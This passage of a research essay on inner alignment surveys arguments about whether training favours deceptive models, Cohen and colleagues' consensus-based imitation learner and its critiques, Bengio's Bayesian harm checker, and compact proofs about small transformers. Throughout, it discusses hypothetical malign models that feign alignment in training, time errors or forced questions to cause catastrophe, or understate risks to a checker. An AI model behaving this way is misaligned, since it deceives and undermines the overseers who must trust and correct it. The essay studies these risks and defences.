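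The second assumption is that the learner's search can return a deceptive policy. Minimising the circuit encourages a quick search, but that search doesn't necessarily return the quickest policy. It might favour policies with short descriptions, and then all the problems with preferring simple programs apply to the policy it returns. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". Avoiding it would require a way of scoring circuits that led the smallest circuit to search only among smallest circuits, which he left as an open problem.

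*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* doesn't exhibit a deceptive circuit, and Hubinger warns that its example doesn't carry over directly to real machine learning. He reasonably concludes that a time penalty can't be the whole solution but could be part of one. Proving a theorem about small circuits would require excluding tasks that call for learning during use, which people now expect of general-purpose AI.

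Kosoy's example does not require the circuit itself to learn. A developer trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games, then uses the predictions to choose replies. If the opponent plans, the smallest accurate circuit may have to contain the opponent's planning. This is expected when the circuit is meant to model an adversary, so Kosoy adds that the games change after training and that the opponent knows they will. During training, the opponent imitates a different agent, one that looks for strategies whose best reply can be countered as strongly as possible. The smallest circuit then contains this agent. The developer wins throughout training by following the predictions, but loses once the games change because the circuit's predictions become misleading.

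This example assumes that the environment contains a capable adversary who knows how deployment will differ from training, and that there is no shortcut for predicting that adversary. A theorem could exclude the example by covering only "generic" problems, a term Christiano lists among the concepts that need clarifying. But a useful assistant has to predict people and other AI systems, some of them hostile, so a theorem that excluded problems with agents in them wouldn't apply to such an assistant.

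### Charging for length and time together

Levin complexity penalises both a program's length and its running time, since a penalty on length alone permits endless computation and a penalty on time alone permits enormous programs. A program L bits long that runs for T steps has complexity L + log₂ T, so doubling the running time adds as much complexity as one more bit of length.

Suppose a 1,000-bit table and a 400-bit search do a task equally well, but the table takes 2¹⁰ steps (about a thousand) and the search takes 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion).

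| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log₂(steps) | Length + √steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,000 | 2¹⁰ | 1,010 | 1,032 |
| Search | 400 | 2⁴⁰ | 440 | 1,048,976 |

The search has a much lower Levin complexity than the table. It runs a billion times as long, but this adds only 30 bits, while its description is 600 bits shorter. Levin complexity counts only the logarithm of running time, so in practice it barely penalises slow programs. The table would have the lower complexity only if the search took more than 2⁶¹⁰ steps, which no physical computer could perform.

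*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* proposes an adjustable penalty, 2 to the power L + f(T), where L is a program's length, T is its running time, and the developer chooses the function f. This ranks programs in the same order as L + f(T), and choosing the logarithm for f gives the Levin ranking. Demski claims that the inverse of f sets a ceiling on computation. Memorising n bits adds n to L + f(T), while calculating them adds f(T) plus the length of a short program, so calculation is preferred only while f(T) is below n. The ceiling is 2ⁿ steps with the logarithm and n² with the square root. A developer who thought that dangerous calculations took cubic time or longer might therefore choose the square root in the hope of excluding them.

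The claim holds in the example. With the square-root penalty, the table scores better by more than a million bits, and the search would have to finish within about 400,000 steps to compete. But that limit depends on how much memorising a calculation replaces. A search with 2⁴⁰ steps would score better than a table if it saved a little over 2²⁰ bits, or about 130 kilobytes. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has room for 16 billion bits, so a search could easily save that much, and the square-root penalty doesn't rule out trillion-step searches in large models.

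Demski has two objections of his own. The first is that a human brain does about the same amount of processing for each new piece of output, so its total running time grows in proportion to its output. Any program needs at least that growth rate just to write its output, so no ceiling of this kind can exclude humanlike intelligence. But this argument is about growth rates, and a developer could instead apply a fixed penalty per step. With a penalty of one bit per thousand steps, a method that takes a million steps for each bit of output would be penalised a thousand times as much as memorising the output. The same penalty would exclude every harmless method that needs that many steps, which might leave the developer with a very weak system.

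His second objection is that a malign model can wait. Suppose it needs to complete one long calculation before it acts, such as recovering an important password from its scrambled form. If a developer wants an AI to control traffic for years, the model can spread the calculation over those years. This adds little to a penalty based on the square root of the total number of steps. A trillion-step calculation adds a million bits by itself, but only about 500 bits in a system that will run for 10¹⁸ steps anyway, and half a bit in one that will run for 10²⁴. A fixed penalty per step would add the same amount however long the system runs, but it has the drawback just described.

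Demski sees no strong reason so far to think that penalising running time helps. He notes that some people think it makes matters worse, because a model with little time benefits more from selecting the calculations that serve its goals. A simple simulation of cause and effect does no such selecting, but it may be too slow.

### What real networks favour

Arguments about simplicity and speed might indicate the inductive bias of gradient descent, even though it doesn't calculate a description length or a Levin score. These arguments don't prove what that bias is.

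*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compares aligned and deceptive models that understand what their developers are training them to do. An aligned model has to store the intended goal, or at least a reference to the part of its knowledge that describes the goal. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and work out for itself that it should score well in training. Hubinger therefore thinks that a bias towards simplicity favours deception. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of the post, adds that deceptive models are slower than aligned ones. But it doubts that developers could exploit this, since a model trained to use less computation would perform too poorly to compete. It also calls Hubinger's claims somewhat speculative.

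Others were more hopeful about speed. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes the view that a deceptive model must track both the intended goal and its own while doing the task, so a sharp penalty on computation might prevent deception. The review offers the minimal-circuit argument as a rebuttal. This is a good answer if the aim is a guarantee, but a weaker one if the aim is only better odds, because it shows that exceptions are possible without showing that they are common.

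The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers both speed and simplicity in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A model that secretly works against its developers has to plan the sabotage and avoid getting caught, which includes keeping its cover stories consistent. This takes computation that an honest model could spend on the task. Carlsmith also suspects that a simpler goal saves little compared with everything else a network stores, and a rough calculation supports this. If a model has a million concepts, 20 bits are enough to refer to any one of them, so swapping one concept for another as the goal saves at most 20 bits. That would be decisive under Solomonoff's weighting, but in a network with room for 16 billion bits it might make no difference, unless training is extremely sensitive to description length.

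Carlsmith gives more weight to a counting argument. Very few goals match what the developers intended, whereas a huge variety of long-term goals would lead a model to behave well in training as a strategy. If many kinds of model score equally well and most of them are deceptive, training seems likely to produce a deceptive one. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone can derive a probability directly from the count, but the argument contributes to his estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that ordinary training of sufficiently capable, goal-directed AI would produce a schemer.

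In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same kind of count wrongly predicts that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network learns a rule that gives a yes or no answer for each combination of seven binary inputs. If the training data covers 64 of the 128 combinations, 2⁶⁴ rules fit the data perfectly, and only one of them is right about the other 64. A rule picked at random from those that fit would get about half of the unseen cases right. Networks do far better than this when the true rule has some structure, so training isn't equally likely to produce every rule that fits.

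In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely networks were to represent different rules before training, and used this to predict what the networks would learn. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with complexity, but the networks' bias towards simple rules was strong enough to cancel out that growth. When the researchers weakened this bias, the networks generalised worse.

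This is good evidence against counting every possibility equally. It is weaker evidence against Hubinger's argument, which already gives simple models more weight. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Hubinger said that they had counted input–output rules, when a sound argument should count the programs or weight settings that produce them. A vast number of weight settings can produce the same rule, and simple rules can usually be produced by more of them. The dispute therefore depends on whether deceptive models are simple in the way that networks favour.

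Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network stores its goal in a separate place, where training could swap one goal for another and leave the rest alone. If a network's aims are spread through many learned habits, there is no 20-bit saving, and a small change would not turn a good predictor into a malign planner. The experiments on small rules can't settle this, both because those networks had no goals and because an honest and a deceptive model may give identical answers on all the training data. The evidence has to come from networks large enough to plan.

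## Acting only when plausible models agree

The arguments about simplicity and speed concern which single model training will return. A learner could instead keep every model that still looks plausible and act only as far as they agree. A malign model could then block an action but couldn't cause one alone. AI safety researchers had discussed this idea before *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proved theorems about one version of it.

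Cohen and colleagues' learner imitates a person, the demonstrator, who remains available to answer questions. The aim is for events to unfold much as they would if she chose every action. Earlier guarantees for imitation covered tasks that restart, as when a driving system gets a new car after every crash. Here, the learner never stops learning and has one continuous run, in which a single mistake may change everything that follows.

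### Taking the lowest probability

A model of the demonstrator is a program that assigns a probability to each action she might take next, given everything that has happened so far. The learner starts with a list of such models and a prior weight for each, with the weights adding up to 1. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again, which gives the posterior weights. Actions the learner chose itself don't count as evidence about her.

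Next, the learner ranks the models by posterior weight and selects a top set. A model is in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses. Suppose there are four models and two possible actions, A and B.

| Model | Posterior weight | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
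| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If α is 0.05, the top set contains the first three models. The learner chooses each action by itself with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to that action, which is 0.85 for A and 0.10 for B. With the remaining probability of 0.05, it asks the demonstrator and carries out whatever she chooses.

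If α is 0.005, the fourth model joins the set. The lowest probability for A falls to 0.01 and the lowest for B stays at 0.10, so the learner now asks with probability 0.89. The new model gives B a high probability, but this doesn't make the learner more likely to choose B without asking, because adding a model can only lower a minimum or leave it unchanged.

Suppose the first model is the true one. The demonstrator will then answer A nine times in ten. That answer cuts the dissenting model's weight to about 0.01% and removes it from the top set. If she answers B, its weight rises to about 8% and it stays. One answer therefore usually removes a dissenting model, but is certain to do so only if the model assigned zero probability to that answer.

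Frequent asking has a small drawback, because it can make an action more likely than if the demonstrator always chose. With the dissenting model in the set, the total probability of B is 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.10, or 0.189, rather than 0.10, because the learner can either choose B itself or ask the demonstrator, who may choose it. While the true model is in the top set, the total can never be more than double the demonstrator's own probability. The learner chooses no action by itself more often than she would, and asking her adds at most the same amount again. An action that she would never take therefore keeps a probability of zero.

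### What the theorems establish

All the results assume realisability, which here means that one of the models on the list is exactly the demonstrator. The list can be very long. For example, it could contain every program that runs in time proportional to its input, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. Let w be the prior weight of the true model, k the number of available actions, and θₜ the probability that the learner asks at step t. It helps to define one more quantity:

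s = k(24/w + 12) / α³

The theorem on asking bounds the expected value of θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + … by s. Asking must therefore become rarer, but it need not stop. For instance, if the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the learner would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and would never stop asking.

Cohen and colleagues also show that the true model stays in the top set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. Its posterior weight can fall if the demonstrator does something she rarely does, but the reciprocal of that weight never rises on average. The reciprocal starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. As long as the reciprocal stays below 1/α, the true model's weight is above α, which is enough to keep it in the set because no combined weight exceeds 1.

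If α is less than w and the true model stays in the set, the imitation becomes steadily more accurate. Let gₜ be the sum, over all actions, of the difference between the probability that the learner chooses the action unaided at step t and the probability that the demonstrator would. The expected value of g₀³ + g₁³ + g₂³ + … is then at most s / (1 − α/w).

Two further theorems compare whole histories. They add an assumption that the authors call fairness: the demonstrator and the rest of the world respond to an action in the same way whether she or the learner chose it. One of them concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the histories that the learner produces differ in probability from those the demonstrator would produce. Over the first t steps, again provided that the true model stays in the set, the divergence is at most

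s^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w).

This grows more slowly than t, so the average divergence per step shrinks towards zero.

The last theorem is about disasters. Let p be the probability that some bad event happens within t steps if the demonstrator chooses every action. Let q be the probability that it happens with the learner in her place and the true model always in the top set. If R stands for t²s / (27p), then

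q ≤ t²s / (log R − 3 log log(1 + R^(1/3)))³.

The upper bound on q goes to zero as p does, so an event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the learner. This holds however bad the event is, whereas earlier guarantees assumed a maximum loss.

But "unlikely enough" is an extremely strict condition. Suppose there are two actions, w is one in a thousand and α is one in a hundred thousand. The true model then stays in the set with probability at least 99%, but s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹, so the limit on asking would let the learner ask every second for more than a trillion years. Even for a single step, the limit on q is uninformative unless p is below about one in 10^1,600,000.

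For short runs, the rule gives a far better limit. The learner at most doubles the probability of any action, so over 20 steps it can multiply the probability of a disaster by at most about a million. A one-in-a-trillion event becomes at most a one-in-a-million event, apart from the 1% chance that the true model drops out. For long runs, repeated doubling makes this limit useless. But the factor at each step is actually 1 + θₜ, so it matters that asking becomes rare.

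Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w disappointing and don't know whether anyone can improve it. Their simulation suggests that the learner can do much better than its bounds guarantee. The simulated demonstrator works at a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives about half a million possible models. A client quits if the recommendations become more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own.

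With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the learner made an average of about 487 queries per 32,768-step run across 20 runs, and no client quit. It queried about 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for the same example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The simulation is still an easy case, because one of the models was exactly right and none was deceptive.

### How low to set the threshold

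The choice of α matters a great deal. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting it a few orders of magnitude below w, but they have no general advice on how to guess w when the developer doesn't know the true model.

Cohen had presented the result to other AI safety researchers in 2021, in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Koen Holtman replied with a case in which α is too high. Ten billion models have equal prior weight, and only one is the true model of the demonstrator. The others have different goals, but they imitate her perfectly until she is distracted enough for the learner to kill her. Up to that point all the models fit the data equally well, so their weights stay equal. If α is one in ten thousand, only ten thousand models fit in the top set. The true model is very unlikely to be among them, so the malign models in the set all agree on killing her.

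Afterwards, the learner asks for help and gets no reply. It eventually concludes that the demonstrator does nothing, and it stops. If α is one in a hundred billion, all ten billion models are in the top set, and the learner asks before it acts because the true model disagrees with the others. Holtman agreed that the method works when α is low enough. His example is consistent with the theorem, since the bound 1 − α/w is negative when α exceeds w and so gives no guarantee.

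### How many questions the learner must ask

A low threshold lets in more malign models, and each may force the learner to ask. In a comment on Cohen's post, Christiano described a case that seems to require an enormous number of questions. There are N models of a person, only one of which is right, and N decisions to make. On one decision, every wrong model recommends the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, only one wrong model recommends against the right action. All N decisions look alike to the learner, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows as 1/w, and Christiano thought w was probably below 2 to the power −10¹⁴ for a model of a human.

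Cohen replied that the early stages would go much faster than this. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the models with more weight than the true one would predict something else, and a single answer would eliminate them all. Eliminating models would take many more questions only once the surviving models could all predict the demonstrator and some were choosing when to err. The important quantity would then be the malign models' weight relative to the true model's.

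Kosoy sketched an algorithm that makes this idea precise in the simplest case, where there are two actions and the models make definite predictions. Suppose malign models have total prior weight at most ε, and the true model has prior weight at least δ.

1. Discard every model with a prior weight below δ.
2. At each step, add up the prior weights of the surviving models that predict each action.
3. If one action leads by more than ε, or no surviving model predicts the other, take it. Otherwise, ask.
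4. After each answer, discard the models that were wrong.

Malign models alone can't create a lead of more than ε, so harmless models must account for part of any larger lead. While the total weight of the surviving models is well above ε, each question removes about half of it, so this stage takes roughly log(1/ε) questions. After that, each question removes at least one model of weight δ or more, so the second stage takes roughly ε/δ questions. If ε is 1% and δ is 0.01%, the total is about 107 questions.

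The sketch assumes that asking is always safe, an assumption Kosoy said people should question. Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the number of questions for people who behave predictably. For people who sometimes act at random, he expected the number to grow as the square of ε/δ, because a malign model could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one obvious error. With the same figures, that would mean about 10,000 questions.

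Christiano and Cohen disagreed mainly about the size of ε/δ. Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If models are a trillion bits long, he said, it wouldn't be surprising for the intended one to need 100 bits more than a malign one. Cohen's best guess was that malign models need more bits. Requiring consensus doesn't resolve this old dispute about complexity, but it makes the answer matter less. If only the most probable model counts, a one-bit disadvantage could be enough to rule out the harmless one. With Kosoy's algorithm, a ten-bit disadvantage might mean asking about a thousand questions.

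### Applying the rule to neural networks

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* discusses a looser version of the method, which Demski calls the consensus algorithm. A developer collects a set of models, perhaps the hundred most probable ones or those produced by a hundred training runs, and the system acts only when they agree. Demski had heard many people discuss this, usually less optimistically than Cohen. He raises five objections, which Cohen answered in the comments.

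Demski's mildest objection is that a hundred models need about a hundred times as much computation as one. He suggests that if a training method has a 10% chance of producing a harmless system, ten runs or so would give a high chance of safety. This is too optimistic even if the runs are independent. Ten runs have only a 65% chance of producing at least one harmless system (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and reaching 99% takes 44 runs. If the chance per run is one in 10,000, reaching 99% takes about 46,000 runs.

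Cohen compares his learner with an idealised one that keeps only the most probable model. Both must consider a great many models to find the best, which takes most of the computation, so keeping the next-best models adds little. Demski accepted the point for idealised learners. But gradient descent adjusts one network step by step rather than comparing many, so it has no next-best models to keep. Earlier versions of the same network are poor substitutes because they resemble the final version, perform worse, and may already contain an early form of whatever is malign in it. Demski therefore expects each extra model to require its full share of computation, both in training and in use.

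His second objection, which also weakened the case for bet A, is that separate runs of one training method probably share its flaws, so forty-four runs may be little better than one. Hubinger made a similar point in a comment on Cohen's post. He cited evidence that networks from the same training process behave much alike, and he expected them to become more alike as they grow.

Hubinger had at first made a stronger criticism, that Cohen assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. He withdrew it after Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, explained that the Bayesian reasoning represents the training process, and that the models training selects from may well be malign. Hubinger then became more enthusiastic about the research, but he still thought most of the danger lay in how gradient descent differs from Bayesian reasoning, since gradient descent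 returns whichever good model is easiest to reach.

Cohen agreed that a collection of networks might share errors, and claimed to have solved the problem only for idealised reasoning. But he thought that diverse models would be available in practice, because a system can't do science without generating and comparing very different hypotheses. Hubinger replied that the search which produces a scientist need not be able to do science. Evolution, for example, doesn't compare theories, but it produced people who do. Hubinger's argument seems better, because even if a network compares many hypotheses internally, the developer still has only one network, and a malign network could misreport which of them it rates as plausible.

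Cohen described the remaining task as extracting diverse models from a neural network. He thought the problem was hard but clear, and that failing to solve it in ten hours would be no reason to give up. Demski replied that people he knew had thought about the consensus algorithm for much longer before abandoning it. Kosoy was more hopeful and suggested starting networks from different random weights, adding noise to their training, or evolving a population of them.

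### When no model is exactly right

Demski's third objection is to the realisability assumption. The learner's list must contain a good model of the demonstrator, and that model must also remain in the top set throughout, so malign models must never get far ahead of it by luck. Cohen had argued that imitation makes the assumption realistic in principle, because a computer can be larger than the person it imitates. Demski replied that even a very conservative count of the possible states of his brain gives 10¹⁰⁰ models, and the learner might have to consider all of them to include an exact copy.

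He gives an example in which the learner imitates a person called Sally. After a while, the leading models all predict her well in ordinary situations, but each is also right, by luck, about a different detail of her personality. A harmless model is right about her opinions on flowers, and a malign one is right about her opinions on butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes a major part of Sally's life, the harmless model may lose so much weight that it drops out before it can adapt. The remaining malign models could then agree on a catastrophic action.

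Cohen responded that gaps in knowledge should affect malign and harmless models equally. If a malign model can contain knowledge of butter but not flowers, a harmless model with the same knowledge should also exist. The comparison then still depends on the total weight of each kind. He added that an intelligent system could easily combine the two models into one that covered both butter and flowers. Demski wasn't persuaded. When no model is exactly right, two of them can keep overtaking each other indefinitely, and he saw no reason to expect a harmless model always to stay within any fixed distance of the top.

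A small error in a model's probabilities can greatly reduce its weight over a long run. Suppose the demonstrator chooses A with probability 0.90, and a harmless model puts this at 0.89. After 100,000 answers, the harmless model will typically have lost weight by a factor of more than 10²² relative to any model that gives exactly 0.90. If that more accurate model is malign and has no harmless counterpart, α would have to be extremely small to keep the harmless one in the top set. The proof that the true model stays in the top set doesn't cover this case, because a model that is only approximately true can keep losing weight on average.

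Cohen and colleagues name realisability as one of the main weaknesses of their results, and they expect some mismatch between any computer model and a real demonstrator. They think a good approximation would plausibly be enough, but they leave the proof to others. Until someone proves it, a developer who used the method on a real person could say it makes malign action harder, but couldn't cite the theorems as a limit on the risk.

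### Control over the questions

Demski's fourth objection, which he considers the decisive one, is that a malign model can use disagreement to control when the learner asks for help, even though it can't determine the learner's action. For example, a self-driving car might ask its driver to take over in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. Any question affects the outside world somehow, so a malign model could wait for a moment when asking would lead to a catastrophe.

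Cohen answered that in imitation learning, when the system asks for help matters less than it seems. If a driver would be startled and crash when asked to take over suddenly, an accurate model of her would predict the crash, and the car would crash without asking her. The solution is to collect better demonstrations. The driver could sit in a simulator and start steering a few seconds before the car needs her, so that she is fully alert before her actions count.

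Cohen's broader reply is that a malign model gets only one chance to err, because the demonstrator's answer then eliminates it. The timing of one question conveys very little information. If a model forces a question at step 469,712, the choice of step carries about 20 bits. Cohen doubts that 20 bits could lead anyone to cause a disaster, even someone who trusted the sender completely. Developers could also add occasional questions at random to make any message harder to recognise.

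The published rule doesn't always eliminate models this quickly. The dissenting model in the earlier example would survive one answer in ten, and a model that departs only slightly from the others may lose little weight each time. There may also be billions of malign models, each of which could force a question. Cohen believed that even a billion well-timed questions would not cause human extinction. He also pointed out that directly causing an action would take a large majority of malign models with compatible aims, whereas a single malign model could do so in an ordinary predictor.

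Demski assumed that a sufficiently intelligent malign model could exploit any way of affecting the world. He would drop the objection if people supplied demonstrations all the time and the learner decided only whether to use them, but then a car trained this way would always need a human driver. Cohen accepted that assuming the worst could be a sensible research strategy, but he didn't think it showed that a 20-bit message was actually dangerous.

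The theorems don't settle this, because their fairness assumption rules out the problem. It requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, which isn't true when a driver has just taken over in an emergency. Cohen may be right that the remaining danger is small, but he relies on estimates of what malign models could achieve with a few bits, which would support the heuristic approach better than the robust one.

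The final objection is that developers can't tell when the danger has passed. Demski says that if they know only the correct program's maximum length, the best upper limit on how long the learner takes to settle on it grows with that length faster than any function a computer can calculate. A malign model can agree with the others for a million years and then disagree. Developers therefore couldn't keep the system somewhere safe until it had finished learning, because it might need help at any time. This is consistent with the theorem on asking, which shows that the system asks less often over time but not that it ever stops.

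Cohen considered this a minor drawback, since one person could be on call for many copies of the system. This addresses the worry about labour but not the fourth objection, which would apply for as long as the system was in use.

### Kosoy's programme

Kosoy treats the consensus rule as one part of a larger plan, which she summarised in a 2021 comment on Demski's post. Other researchers were already proving weak guarantees about deep learning and gradually strengthening them. She wanted to start instead with algorithms that have strong guarantees but are impractical to run, and make them more practical. She hoped the two efforts would eventually meet.

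She expected some version of the rule to control malign models that act through a system's ordinary outputs, as long as the learner's prior weights were good enough. Good weights are hard to find because the learner is part of the world it has to model, and much smaller than it. She proposed using infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can leave out the parts of reality that the learner lacks the computing power to model. This could replace the assumption that some model is exactly right. Christiano was fairly uncertain whether it would work.

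Her plan also avoids the problem in Demski's car example, because the first system would help researchers design a second one and wouldn't do anything as urgent as driving. She accepted that a more cautious system would be less capable, and thought developers would have to choose the balance according to outside dangers, such as competing unaligned AI systems. They would need a separate defence against models that attack through the physical side effects of computation. The best one she knew was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but she warned that it might require too much computation to be practical.

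For deep learning, Kosoy suggested training a network to be a cautious predictor in many different artificial environments. It would score well for accurate predictions, badly for wrong ones, and zero for requests for help. If the real world were like another random draw from the same collection of environments, the network could not distinguish use from training, and so could not make errors only in use. Its record in training would then be good evidence of how it would behave in use.

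Hubinger objected that a competitive system would need data such as internet text, from which it could learn the date and much about its own situation. Kosoy replied that this amounts to denying realisability, which Cohen's theorems also need. Both seem right. Kosoy's proposal is no worse than Cohen's theorems in this respect, but that doesn't make either apply to a real network.

### From imitation to limits on harm

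Another commenter pointed out to Cohen, who agreed, that an imitator can't do much better than the person it imitates, so developers would have a strong incentive to replace it with something more capable. Later work has applied the same caution to systems that pursue rewards and to systems that judge whether a proposed action is safe.

Developers often train a language model to predict human text and then train it further with rewards, while penalising it for straying too far from the original predictor. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues argue that this penalty becomes unreliable for advanced systems. A Bayesian predictor that is uncertain about what a trusted person would do must give some probability to things she would never do. If a model with 1% of the predictor's weight assigns a probability of 100% to her taking some terrible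 action, the predictor gives that action a probability of at least 1%. The penalty for taking it is then less than seven bits, which a large reward could easily outweigh.

They propose replacing the ordinary predictor with a cautious imitator like the one above. If any model in the top set assigns the terrible action zero probability, the imitator does too, and the penalty becomes infinite. They summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

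*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers a separate system that checks each action before an agent carries it out. The checker keeps several hypotheses about the world and looks for plausible ones under which the action would be dangerous. Suppose there are three hypotheses, with weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, under which the chance of harm is 0.1%, 0.2% and 2% respectively. If the checker allowed risks of up to 1%, it would approve the action using the weighted average of 0.32% but reject it using the highest estimate.

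If the true hypothesis is among those considered, the highest estimate can't be lower than the true probability of harm. A malign hypothesis could then make the checker reject a safe action, but not approve a dangerous one. However, a single implausibly pessimistic hypothesis could block nearly every action, so the limit on which hypotheses count as plausible again has to balance safety against usefulness. The method also needs a definition of harm, and it has the same difficulty of ensuring that the true hypothesis stays in the set.

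Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has included this kind of checker in a broader proposal called Scientist AI. He and his colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and he launched a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to pursue it. One component of a Scientist AI would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own. People could use it for research, or to block an agent's actions when the estimated risk was too high.

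The proposal depends on training a neural network to approximate the probabilities that ideal Bayesian reasoning would give, since nobody can calculate them exactly. The four-step argument applies to that network too. It might contain an inner optimiser that estimates risks accurately during training and understates one later. Using the highest risk estimate gives no protection if the network omits the hypothesis that predicts the harm. The published bounds assume ideal probabilities, so to apply them to a real checker, a developer would also need a limit on how far the network's estimates can differ from the ideal ones, including on the rare actions where an error would matter most.

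## Proving or estimating what a trained system will do

A developer could look for that limit in the finished network. The developer can read all its weights, which together with the input determine its output. An argument from the weights also avoids the dispute about which models training tends to favour, because it concerns only the model that training produced. But a large network has billions of weights and far more possible inputs than anyone could try. Some researchers therefore prove statements about very small networks. Others estimate a network's behaviour without proving it, or leave its workings aside and try to prove that its actions can't cause harm.

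### Proofs about a very small network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Transformers are the kind of network behind today's language models, but each of these has only one layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, they answer correctly for about 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

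With so few sequences, a computer can prove the network's exact accuracy by trying them all. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 tokens.

A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that their networks compute a weight for each of the four numbers and copy the most heavily weighted one to the output. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight.

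The researchers proved that a network of this design gets a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. For the sequence 12, 40, 57, 9, the simpler ones also end in 9, have 57 as their largest number, and contain at most one other value, either 12 or 40. A computer can therefore check only the simpler sequences and count a sequence as wrong if any of its simpler versions fails. Even shorter proofs vary two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for the third.

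| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Try only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Vary two numbers at a time, with careful error limits | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Vary two numbers at a time, with cruder error limits | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The last two proofs differ in how they handle a number that affects two parts of the calculation. The cruder one finds the worst case for each part separately, so it may assume two different values for the same number. The more careful one first separates out the average effect, which avoids much of the resulting loss.

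Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally guaranteed less. One guaranteed a correct answer for only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. The guarantees were tighter for networks that matched the researchers' description more closely, so a proof can test whether someone has understood a network.

A proven accuracy of 95.3% is far too low to guard against an inner optimiser. The proof permits wrong answers on about 790,000 sequences, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong, and a malign model might need only one wrong answer. The theorems could use a different score, such as one that counts only disastrous answers, but a proof would still permit many more of those than the network would produce.

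Gross and colleagues identify compounding noise as the main obstacle to better proofs. A weight matrix may contain a clear pattern plus small leftovers that follow no pattern anyone can describe. The leftovers may largely cancel in practice, but without a reason to rule out the worst case, a proof has to cover the possibility that they all push in the worst direction. When the researchers simplified four matrices separately and combined the results, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

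### How large a network can be

More layers give errors more chances to grow. *BlockCert* (2025) gives a formula for how much a simplified copy of a network can differ from the original, and applies it to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. Suppose a network has 22 blocks of layers and the copy of each block adds an error of at most 0.01. If no block enlarges the errors it receives, the total error is at most 0.22. If each block could double them, the limit would be about 42,000.

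*BlockCert* assumes that a transformer's blocks don't enlarge errors, because nobody can yet prove this for a real transformer. It also measures each block's error on a set of test prompts, so a model that behaves differently on some rare input could pass unnoticed. The paper therefore disclaims any guarantee for all inputs.

Proofs that avoid such assumptions still cover only small networks. Since the work on four numbers, researchers have written compact proofs for networks that do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and related operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the bottleneck for larger models is that people have to write the proofs by hand. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies attention patterns over a range of similar inputs in an artificial transformer of up to four layers, and demonstrates a practical use on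 a model with 1,218 weights. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also describes compact proofs as limited to small models, along with a related method that verifies parts of networks.

Another option is to build networks that are easier to verify. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies transformers designed so that a computer can convert them into readable Python code. Some of these programs scored perfectly on a random test set but gave wrong answers on other inputs. On one counting task, the researchers added training examples with larger counts, and the retrained programs then answered every input in the checked range correctly. This is what a developer would want from verification, but checking took too much computation to cover more than small ranges of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) also builds networks for verification, after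 attempts to extract something checkable from ordinary networks failed. It doesn't attempt to verify whole language models.

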